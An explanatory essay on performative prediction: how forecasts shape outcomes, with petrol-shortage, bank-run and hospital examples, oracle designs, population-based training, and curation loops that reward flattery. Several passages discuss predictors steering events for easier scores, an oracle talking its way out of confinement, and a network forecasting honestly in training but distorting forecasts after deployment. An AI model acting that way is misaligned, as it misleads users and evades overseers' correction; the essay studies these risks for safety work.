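The simplest method is repeated retraining. Each month, say, the newspaper refits its predictor to the frequency of shortages in the month before. Suppose it starts at 0. Shortages then occur on 20% of weekends, so the next forecast is 0.2. That forecast produces a frequency of 0.3, and the sequence continues

0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375, …

towards 0.4. (A real month has too few weekends to give exact frequencies, so the actual sequence would wobble.) Each refit looks for the number that best matches outcomes that have already happened. No forecast can change those outcomes, so the refit has no reason to prefer a forecast that would have produced easier ones.

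Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, follows the slope of the error downhill and can go either way. In the petrol town that slope is the sum of two parts:

0.1 = (p − 0.4) + (0.5 − p).

The first part is the change in error as p changes with the true probability held fixed. The second part comes from p's influence on the true probability. Stop-gradient methods remove the second part by treating the outcome as a constant. The remaining slope is zero at 0.4, so training settles there. If the program keeps both parts, the slope is 0.1 everywhere, so training lowers the forecast until it reaches 0.

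A program can optimise the score directly without any information about drivers. A reinforcement learning program could publish 0 in some weeks and 0.4 in others, measure average errors of 0.20 and 0.24, and then keep publishing 0. The network, the town and the scoring rule can be the same as before, but only this program compares forecasts by what happened after it published them.

Retraining also doubles the town's shortages, from 20% to 40% of weekends, as the forecasts settle. But the loop restores agreement between the forecast and the frequency of shortages, not any particular number of shortages, provided that it trains on all the outcomes and nobody selects among predictors by their results. If drivers became more nervous and the fixed point moved to 0.7, retraining would move the forecast to 0.7 as well. The weekly route planner, by contrast, kept restoring the same short journey.

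Engineers may still be tempted to optimise directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues, who write for people who build such models, consider the optimal point usually more desirable than the stable one because its error is lower. But it is harder to find, since the developer has to learn how the world responds to many different models. It is also harder to verify, because the developer would have to show that the model beats every alternative, whereas checking for stability only requires retraining the model and seeing whether it changes.

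The temptation is greatest when the honest forecast has the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can have the highest error of any model, even when retraining converges to it. This happens in a variant of the petrol example where a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point is 0.5, and retraining approaches it. Its expected squared error is 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an error of 0.10. A developer who looked only at the error would conclude that retraining had produced the worst possible predictor.

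Retraining doesn't always converge, either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't shift too much when the model changes, and that it can fail to converge if any of their conditions is missing. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The retrained model then forecasts 20%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. No forecast for these patients stays accurate once the unit acts on it, so retraining keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold.

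Direct optimisation does settle, on a forecast of exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care. This forecast scores best, with an expected squared error of 0.13, but 90% of the patients die. A forecast slightly above 70% would save most of them but raise the error to about 0.41.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A prediction that remains accurate after people act on it can also be deadly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Suppose that 40% of some group of patients would survive with full treatment, but a model gives them a 95% chance of dying. Their doctors withdraw treatment, nearly all of them die, and the records match the forecast. Retraining on those records cannot correct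 the mistake, because nobody in the group received full treatment and so the records don't show that many would have survived with it.

There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, the probability of a run is

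q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts comes true. The bank is fairly safe if the paper prints 10% and will probably fail if it prints 90%, yet a reader who checked the forecasts against events would find both equally accurate.

Repeated retraining ends at one of the two outer points, depending on where it starts. A first forecast of 0.5 leads to a true probability of 0.476, and later forecasts drift down towards 0.1. A first forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.718, and later ones climb towards 0.9. The middle point is a threshold that retraining moves away from. (A single bank cannot fail every month, so one has to imagine many similar banks, or a predictor that revises its number several times before publication.)

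A predictor that minimises squared error directly does best by announcing that a run is certain, even though that forecast is not a fixed point. This raises the true probability to 94.6% and lowers the expected error to 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%. Nothing in its score concerns banks or depositors, and it causes the run only because a near-certain run is easy to predict.

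### Answers that nobody reads

The oldest proposed repair removes the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants as much reward as possible and would use its answers to talk its way out of confinement. Their counterfactual oracle occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, an event they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

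R = I_E × S,

where S is a proper score and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn points only in cases where nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best to report what would happen if the answer stayed secret. Unlike stop-gradient training, this should work even if the model has already acquired the goal of maximising its reward, as long as it cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

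The drawback is that the oracle's answers predict what will happen if nobody reads them. Suppose the petrol town has shortages on 20% of weekends when the paper prints no forecast. The oracle will report 20%, but once drivers have read that, the true probability is 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

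The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from erased answers. If the system erased one petrol forecast in a hundred, it would get one training example about every two years. Someone must also be able to measure the correct answer during an erasure. An oracle can't learn whether a medical treatment works unless somebody gives the treatment without having seen the forecast. And after an erasure the owners must not ask a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

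Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read a counterfactual answer is no longer in the situation it describes. This is a serious drawback for a driver who wants to know whether there will be petrol. It matters less to an editor deciding whether to publish a forecast, who may want to know what would happen without one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the answer, but it must come from a short list, such as "yes" and "no". A one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the machine. Several oracles could be combined to get round this limit. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, two oracles could each supply five of the ten bits needed, but the combined messages might be dangerous even if each is harmless alone.

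But even a short answer can cause a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise that this oracle is safe from self-fulfilling answers only when the best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it. The worst questions for it are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

### A forecast for each response

People who read a forecast can affect the outcome by acting on it, so a predictor could give a separate forecast for each action they might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) applies this to Covid-19. In a simplified model, the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because forecasting many cases triggers the distancing that prevents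 them, while forecasting few cases means there is no distancing and many cases follow. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditional on. The list of responses must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The forecast can still influence which dish the diner chooses, and therefore whether they enjoy the meal.

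Even with a complete list, the predictor can influence which response people choose. In Hudson's intensive care example, the honest forecasts are a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would give the care, and the expected squared error would be 0.16. If the predictor instead forecasts a risk above 90% with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The forecast of 90% without care is then correct, the expected error falls to 0.09, and nobody tests the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of misreporting in general.

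One remedy is for the hospital to choose its response partly at random, so that any forecast could be tested, but Hudson points out that people would sometimes have to take very bad actions on purpose. Another remedy is to reward the predictor according to how well things turn out for the person who takes its advice. This encourages it to steer that person to the best option, but someone has to define a good outcome. The second remedy also gives up the main attraction of a predictor without goals, since training would now reward it for its effects on the world.

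Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only inaccuracy. In the petrol town, this means subtracting q(1 − q), the error due to chance, and keeping (p − q)², which is zero only at the honest forecast of 0.4. The predictor can no longer improve its score by making the world more predictable. In the bank example, all three fixed points would get the same perfect score.

Nobody knows q, so the evaluator has to estimate the error from chance by comparing cases in which people received the same forecast and responded in the same way, with at least two cases for each response. A hospital with thousands of similar patients could do this, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a single financial crisis.

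Hudson's solution is to make two predictors compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the other's, so the two scores add up to zero. If one predictor steers the hospital towards a more predictable response, the other's forecasts become easier too, and the advantage cancels out. Misreporting also becomes risky, because the other predictor can gain by reporting honestly. Suppose both predictors claim a 95% risk of death with extra care, and the hospital acts on whichever forecast is more favourable for each option. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital will give the care. The honest predictor's expected error is then 0.16, and the other's is 0.72.

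Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training program optimised the score directly, including each forecast's influence on the decision. Without the competition, accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, while the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the competition, both kept improving. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model also removed steering the model had already learned, and did so faster than ordinary training with the incentive to steer removed.

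The proofs assume that both predictors have the same information, and Hudson leaves weaker assumptions to future work. The scheme gives each predictor a strict incentive to be accurate only about the option that people choose. This may be enough for a hospital that wants the best treatment, but a researcher who wants to learn about the rejected options also needs to make some choices at random.

### Ranges instead of numbers

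Conditional forecasts don't help much when the response is the shifting mood of thousands of depositors, because nobody could list the possible responses in advance. Heitzig proposes that the oracle answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting probability must still lie in the set. Every probability in the set must also be one that readers could bring about by acting on some part of it. Several sets may qualify, and the oracle reports the smallest, which Heitzig proves always exists.

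For simple questions, the calculation resembles repeated retraining. It starts with the probability if the oracle gives no answer, works out what the probability would be if the oracle announced that number, and repeats this step with each result. If the petrol town's probability without a forecast is 0.2, the sequence is 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. The oracle's answer is then "between 20% and 40%", provided that drivers' reaction to a range always falls between their reactions to the numbers in it. Drivers who act on any number in this range will produce a probability between 30% and 40%, so the answer remains true.

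This rule can still be biased towards one outcome. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely a startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. The self-fulfilling answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chance of success without any answer is 0.4. Starting from 0.4, the calculation moves down towards 0.1 and never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. A less biased version gives a range covering all the self-fulfilling answers, but a range of 0.1 to 0.9 is too wide to help the founder much. Both versions also require estimates of how people would react to many different answers, although only the announced answer produces evidence.

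### Who chooses the fixed point

In Scientist AI, the scaffold and not the Predictor decides what to publish. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require the Predictor to treat a published forecast as an intervention, something done to the world from outside. Normally, a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run is also evidence that the forecaster had seen something wrong with the bank. An intervention removes that inference. The Predictor has to work out what would follow if the system published 90%, without changing its beliefs about the bank's past. For a question y in context x, the scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

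q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do" marks the intervention. This is the fixed-point condition again. In the petrol town, the Predictor would answer 0.2 for a published forecast of 0, 0.4 for one of 0.4, and 0.7 for one of 1, and the scaffold would publish 0.4. No training signal passes from the published number back to the Predictor, which has the same purpose as a stop-gradient method. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the number that comes closest.

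The main drawback is that the Predictor must model how people react to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on small, deliberately created cases of performative prediction. A manipulative system would need the same knowledge, so the design relies on consequence-invariant training to remove any incentive for the Predictor to use it that way.

When there are several fixed points, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Any rule for ranking them has to use something other than accuracy, because they are all accurate. Publishing the top-ranked prediction then helps bring about the outcome it predicts. In the bank example, publishing 10% instead of 90% lowers the chance of a run by 80 percentage points.

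A scaffold that always publishes the least harmful fixed point therefore has a goal in the sense of effective goal pursuit. It reliably moves the world towards less harm, and if depositors became more nervous, it would search again and adjust its answer. The Predictor inside it still has no goal, since it only estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any discretion over which answer to publish. In this design, the Predictor could do so only by giving false estimates of the consequences or the harm, which its training is supposed to prevent.

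The other methods also involve this choice. Direct optimisation selects the most predictable outcome. With repeated retraining, the outcome depends on the first forecast, so an engineer who starts the bank predictor at 0.5 instead of 0.7 makes the bank safer, perhaps without knowing or intending it. An engineer who understands the loop can use the starting value to pick the outcome. Under Heitzig's rule, the oracle doesn't choose, but the designers still have to decide between the smallest set and the even-handed one. They can at least do this before anyone knows which outcome the decision will favour.

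A rule about harm also has to specify whose harm counts. If the bank is sound, forecasting a 10% chance of a run protects both the bank and its customers. If the bank is insolvent and depositors don't know it, the same forecast may be just as accurate, but it will encourage them to leave their savings where they are likely to lose them.

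## Selecting predictors by how well they do after deployment

Suppose the newspaper in the petrol town trains three predictors on old records, without rewarding any of them for influencing drivers. Because of small random differences, they forecast 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The newspaper prints each one's forecasts for a while and keeps the predictor with the lowest squared error. In this town, a forecast of p has an expected error of 0.2 + 0.1p, so the three have expected errors of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25. The newspaper will tend to keep the first, although only the second is accurate. If it then trains new versions that vary around 0.3 and repeats the process, the forecasts will drift towards 0.

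The paper is running an outer loop, a slower process that compares trained models and keeps, copies or adjusts the better ones. The inner loop, which trains each model, compares its forecasts with existing records. The outer loop compares what happened after the forecasts were published, so a model gets credit if its forecasts calm drivers.

A newspaper in a single town would hardly notice the difference. Weekend results are so noisy that a gap of 0.01 would stand out clearly only after about 1,800 weekends, or 35 years, with each predictor. A company that published forecasts in 4,000 similar towns could see the gap in one weekend.

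### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiments on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it warns of. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning method will exploit these changes to improve its score. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists auto-induced distributional shift as one of two main challenges that arise when a system's data change, but describes it as something a system does in pursuit of reward. The original definition also covers changes that earn no reward.

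Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the petrol town, an incentive to forecast 0 is present because forecasts are scored by squared error. Monthly retraining hides this incentive, but choosing predictors by their published results reveals it. Even then, the paper's predictors may not pursue it, because a few dozen weekends are too few to tell them apart.

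Hiding an incentive does not remove it, and a change to the training method can reveal it even if the score stays the same. The behaviour can also happen by accident while the incentive is hidden. A news feed with no incentive to change its readers' opinions may still change them, because it has no incentive to preserve them.

### The supervised test

To isolate the effect, Krueger and colleagues built a prediction task simple enough that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. At each step, a learner guesses two numbers with no information to base the guesses on. Both numbers average zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, which makes the first exactly zero.

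For a number with mean zero and variance v, the expected squared error of a guess g is

v + g².

Guessing zero for both is therefore always best for the present step. But a learner that guesses just above 0.5 for the second number pays about 0.25 extra now and saves σ² at the next step, so the habit pays in the long run whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, the errors over ten steps are:

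| Guesses | First step | Each later step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 0 and just above 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 13.5 |

Gradient descent does not account for this saving, because the next step's variance does not appear in the slope of the error for the second guess, ŷ₂. That slope averages 2ŷ₂, which always pushes the guess back towards zero. Learners trained this way almost never failed the test.

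Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The method trains many learners at once. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, weights included, and randomly alters the settings. In this test, it ranked learners by their error on the last step of the interval. A learner whose guess was above 0.5 on the step before had an easier task on the last step, so it ranked higher and the program was more likely to copy it.

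With this outer loop, large populations often failed the test, even though the loss function was the same throughout. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that has strayed far enough by luck, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Each learner in this experiment has only two adjustable numbers, too few to represent a goal. But the population as a whole passes the causal test for an agent. If an experimenter changed the rule so that guesses below −0.5 removed the variance, copying would favour low guesses, whereas a learner with frozen weights would keep guessing as before.

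### Playing against one's past self

A second test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays each round against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point next time. Krueger and colleagues set up the training to count only the present reward, so a learner that responds to its training as intended will defect. Learners defected without an outer loop, but with population-based training they often cooperated if the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

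Cooperation may appear because the outer loop judges results over a longer period than the inner loop does. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which added up the rewards over the whole interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so it tends to have a good score when the program ranks it.

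The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If a learner in the habit of cooperating switches to defecting, the first defection earns 1/2, but each later one earns −1/2. The average for defecting falls until cooperating has the higher average again. The learner settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in 10 of Krueger and colleagues' 30 runs, including three of the five they show.

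These failures occurred after a contrived start, in which the experimenters planted a memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and fixed the learner's previous move as cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting. So a method that counts only the present reward can still lead to behavior that favors future reward, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that to happen often.

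The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives something up to make the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop, and Q-learning did not settle on cooperation in any run. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

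Context swapping works only if there is a delay between the behaviour and its benefit. It would not help the petrol town, where a forecast affects what happens on the same weekend that the paper uses to score it.

### A simulated news feed

In a simulation closer to a real product, Krueger and colleagues modeled a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a reader will click, and the site puts that article at the top. Readers become more interested in the topic of the top article. They also visit more often if they like that article, so the types of reader the site already serves well gradually become a larger share of its audience.

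The experimenters ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, from matching starting points. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of readers faster, and their interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

The simulation guarantees some change of this kind, so the relevant question is how much selection adds. At equal accuracy, runs with population-based training showed more change than runs without it only when accuracy was above 60%, and showed less below that. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. They may be right, but accuracy also rises as readers become more alike, so the threshold may partly reflect how much readers had already changed in each run.

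Context swapping failed here because the copies of the site soon had different readers, and a recommender suited to one readership was poorly suited to the next. The main result also depended on a nearly even mix of readers at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests. The experiment shows that selection can increase a feed's influence on its readers, but not how much it does so in any real feed.

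### Can gradient descent steer by itself?

Population-based training is an example of one of the four routes by which, according to Hudson, a predictor could come to steer events even if nobody deliberately trained it on the effects of its forecasts:

- The model contains a search, built in or learned, that picks whichever prediction has the highest expected score.
- Some selection pressure other than gradient descent acts on it, such as population-based training or economic competition.
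- It learns only from historical data but generalises in an unwanted way once its outputs can affect events.
- Developers build it by a method that doesn't rely on gradient updates.

People have argued at length about whether gradient descent could produce steering without help from selection, partly in response to Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019). The story's characters disagree about a machine built to predict as accurately as possible. An intern worries that it will have to choose between several self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician points out that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what has already happened, whereas reinforcement learning would search for whatever scores best. Demski did not mean any character to have the whole answer.

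Two days later, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* by John Maxwell (2019) offered a reward for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong. Maxwell argued that a learning program treats data about itself like any other data. It might learn that a certain forecasting machine exists without identifying that machine as itself, and then nothing would lead it to choose its outputs for their effects.

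A commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that training would favour a model that found self-fulfilling forecasts, because its predictions would come true. The two then realised that Finnveden had in mind a model that makes live predictions and learns from the results, while Maxwell meant training on a fixed set of records. Finnveden agreed that training on fixed records would probably not produce the problem. Maxwell answered that even with live predictions, gradient descent would not "play the future forward" to work out how an update changes later data.

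Finnveden illustrated the point with a different algorithm, which changes itself at random by an amount proportional to its error. He expected it to end up at self-fulfilling forecasts. In the petrol town, it would spend much of its time near a forecast of 0, where its error is lowest and it therefore changes least. That forecast isn't self-fulfilling, but Finnveden was right that the algorithm would respond to its own influence, unlike gradient descent with outcomes held fixed.

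Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, described a predictor that drifts to an extreme even though nothing rewards it for influencing outcomes. Each day it announces either A or B, and it announces each as often as it estimates that outcome happens. It treats its announcements as having no effect. In fact, B always happens after it announces B, while A happens only 99% of the time after it announces A. If it announces B on half of all days, B happens on 50.5% of them. Its estimate for B therefore rises gradually, and eventually it announces B every day.

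In the same discussion, Demski gave the example of a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next predictions reinforce them. Demski suggested that the machine and the person together are optimising for predictability, although neither is trying to.

So gradient descent can be part of a loop that makes people more predictable. But its direction depends on how people respond, and the score may get worse. In the petrol town, for instance, retraining from an initial forecast of 0 raises the error from 0.20 to 0.24.

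A machine may make self-fulfilling forecasts even if it isn't aware of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, the sequel to Maxwell's post, describes a forecaster that has learned that some machine's predictions always come true. To predict an event, it has to guess what that machine will predict, work out what would happen as a result, and revise its guess until it matches that outcome. It does this whether or not it recognises the machine as itself.

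People still disagree about what a very capable network might do once training ends. If part of a network starts distorting forecasts during training to make later ones easier, those forecasts become less accurate, so gradient descent weakens whatever caused the distortion. Those who are still worried reply that a network able to recognise training could make honest forecasts there and start distorting them only after deployment, when gradient descent would not penalise it. Others respond that a network would first go through a stage of doing this badly, when it would sometimes mistake training for deployment and training would correct it. Neither side has an experiment that settles this.

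### Evidence from language models

No one seems to have repeated the Krueger tests with a large language model. One difficulty is that the tests compare training methods rather than models that are already trained. An experimenter could describe the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt, but a model that cooperated might only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. Training the model further in the game, with rewards only for the present move, would be a cleaner test.

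There is a fairly strong theoretical argument that the first stage of training doesn't reward a model for making later text easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on human text "consequence-blind", because the text exists before the model predicts it. A comment on the post gives an example in which a model predicts two words. If the first word is 0, the second is always 0, but if the first is 1, the second is hard to guess. A model that made its own task easier would predict 0 too often for the first word. Training doesn't reward this, because the model sees the true first word before predicting the second, whatever it predicted. The post adds that the text's independence from model predictions partly breaks down once models learn from text that other models have influenced.

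A language model can look ahead without steering. It can use spare computation on an easy word to prepare for a hard one, without making the hard word itself more predictable. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested for such preparation by blocking the training signal that would reward it. Small models did very little of this preparation, and larger ones did more.

Later training is a more likely source of steering. Murphy, who helped run an early test for it, expected training on human feedback to create an incentive to steer because it rewards whole responses. The model writes the opening and is rewarded for how the rest turns out, so it can get more reward by choosing an opening that is easy to finish well.

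One finding fits this expectation. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared ordinary language models with versions trained on human feedback. A simple program that read a model's internal activity predicted words up to three places ahead more accurately for the feedback-trained versions. The paper attributes this to their writing "a future that is more predictable". But the training rewarded responses that people liked, and the predictability may just be a side effect of writing in a narrower range of styles. The predicted words are also the model's own, so the finding is at most loosely related to changing what readers do.

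### Live metrics, A/B tests and customers

Companies that choose among models by their results in use are running an outer loop too. The risk is limited while a single model is being trained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual training phases run once, in sequence, and that the results of fine-tuning don't change the first phase. The loop closes over several releases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a model's outputs influence its users, users adapt their prompts, automated evaluators shape later training data, and fine-tuning changes the next deployed model.

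In the simplest case, a company saves several checkpoints of a model, tries each on live users and keeps the one with the best results. Choosing the best of eight provides at most three bits of information. That is far too little to build an elaborate scheme, but it is enough to select for a more reassuring tone if some checkpoints already have one. The effect can accumulate if each release starts from the checkpoint chosen in the previous round.

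Even a sensible measure can favour influence over accuracy. Suppose a bakery's daily demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 loaves, and it bakes as many as its forecasting program predicts it will sell. A program that always predicts 100 is wrong by 20 loaves on one day in three. One that always predicts 80 is never wrong, because the bakery sells out at 80 every day. But with that program the bakery misses an average of 20 sales a day, compared with about 7 with the other. An owner who chooses the program whose forecasts best match sales will therefore keep the one that loses more business.

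An A/B test gives one version of a product to some users and another version to the rest. Each version normally keeps the same users for the whole test, so any change it causes in them affects its results. Context swapping was meant to break up this arrangement. In a one-day test, a slow change in people's habits has little time to improve a version's results. A three-month test is better at catching slow harms, such as users growing tired of the product, but it also rewards slow influence.

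A company can remove some of this reward by testing candidates silently. Suppose the newspaper prints its current predictor's forecast of 0.4, while the company records the new candidates' forecasts without publishing them. The true chance of a shortage is then 0.4 for every candidate. A candidate that forecasts 0.3 has an expected error of 0.25, and one that forecasts 0.4 has an expected error of 0.24, which reverses the ranking that favoured the calmer forecast.

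Silent testing is biased toward the predictor already in use when more than one forecast would be self-fulfilling. If the current predictor announces a 90% chance of a bank run, the run happens 90% of the time. A silent rival that forecasts 10% then has an expected squared error of 0.73, against 0.09 for the current predictor, even though the rival's forecast would have been just as accurate if it had been published instead.

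Customers can create the same selection pressure without anyone designing a test. Several firms might sell shortage forecasts to newspapers in different towns. Each firm trains its predictors only on old records and ignores what happens after publication, but the newspapers check and drop the firms with the larger errors. The surviving firms are more likely to be those whose forecasts calmed their towns, and new entrants copy them. An auditor could inspect every training run and find no reward for influence, because the selection happens when the newspapers decide which contracts to renew.

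## Retraining models on their own selected outputs

The newspapers in that market choose between whole predictors. People can also choose between individual outputs of one model, and a developer can train the next model on the chosen outputs. This is usually called curation. The training can be simple imitation, in which a program adjusts the weights to make the chosen outputs more probable. But repeating this process enough times has the same effect as training a model to please whoever selects the outputs.

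### How imitation becomes optimisation

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and developers can train later models on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the long-run effect of such a loop.

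In their analysis, a user sees K outputs and picks output x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)),

where r(x) is the reward, a number for how much users like output x. An output whose reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, is twice as likely to be picked from the same set. The developer trains the next model to match the picked outputs as closely as possible, without knowing r and without seeing the rejected outputs.

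If K is very large, every set contains nearly the same mixture, so the denominator hardly varies. An output's share of the picks is then its original share weighted by e^r, and a model that matches the picks has

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / E_t[e^r].

Here p_t(x) is the probability that the model produces x after t rounds. E_t[e^r] is the average of e^r over that model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is exact only in the limit as K grows. It also requires that the average is finite, the developer trains only on picked outputs, and the new model can match any distribution.

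Over t rounds with the same reward, each output's probability gains a factor of e^r t times, so p_t is proportional to p_0 × e^(tr). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is also the solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning chatbots. That method looks for the distribution π that maximises

E_π[r] − β D(π‖p_0),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the original model, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. With β = 1/t, multiplying by t and collecting terms gives

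t E_π[r] − D(π‖p_0) = ln Z − D(π‖p_t),

where Z is the sum of p_0 × e^(tr) over all outputs. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence on the right is zero only when π equals p_t. The curated model is therefore the best possible one by this measure. Each further round lowers β, which weakens the pull of the original model.

Suppose a chatbot opens 1% of its answers with a compliment, and each round of retraining on the answers users choose doubles the odds of a compliment. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds.

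| Round | Answers that open with a compliment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

Every round is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward in the loss. Yet if opening with a compliment earns a reward of ln 2 and β is 1/7, the model from round seven scores 0.117 on the reinforcement learning objective, compared with 0.007 for the original model and 0.035 for a model that always opens with a compliment.

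Real loops are slower because users see only a few outputs at a time. When users choose among K outputs, each round multiplies any output's probability by less than K. If users chose between pairs and still preferred compliments two to one, compliments would need 16 rounds to make up more than half of the outputs.

The loop as a whole responds to what users want, so if they turned against compliments, the odds of a compliment would halve each round. But the loop becomes slower to reverse as it runs. After 20 rounds the odds exceed 10,000 to 1, and it would take 14 rounds of the opposite preference to bring compliments back below half.

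Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of at least two and a bounded reward, the average of e^r keeps rising until the variance of e^r falls to zero. The model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce. In the idealised loop, an output that the original never produces can't appear later, because retraining multiplies its probability, which is zero. A real network could still generalise from the selected outputs to new ones.

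They also ran the loop on a small image generator trained on photographs in ten classes. In each round it generated 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selection can therefore cause a large change that nobody asked for, if that change is correlated with the reward.

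Enough data from outside the loop can limit this. If half of the chatbot's training data in each round came from the original model, compliments would level off at about 7% of answers, compared with about 80% if only a tenth did. Ferbach and colleagues guarantee a limit on the model's total drift only when curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is under a quarter when users choose among four outputs. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the data in their experiment, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose before levelling off.

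### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

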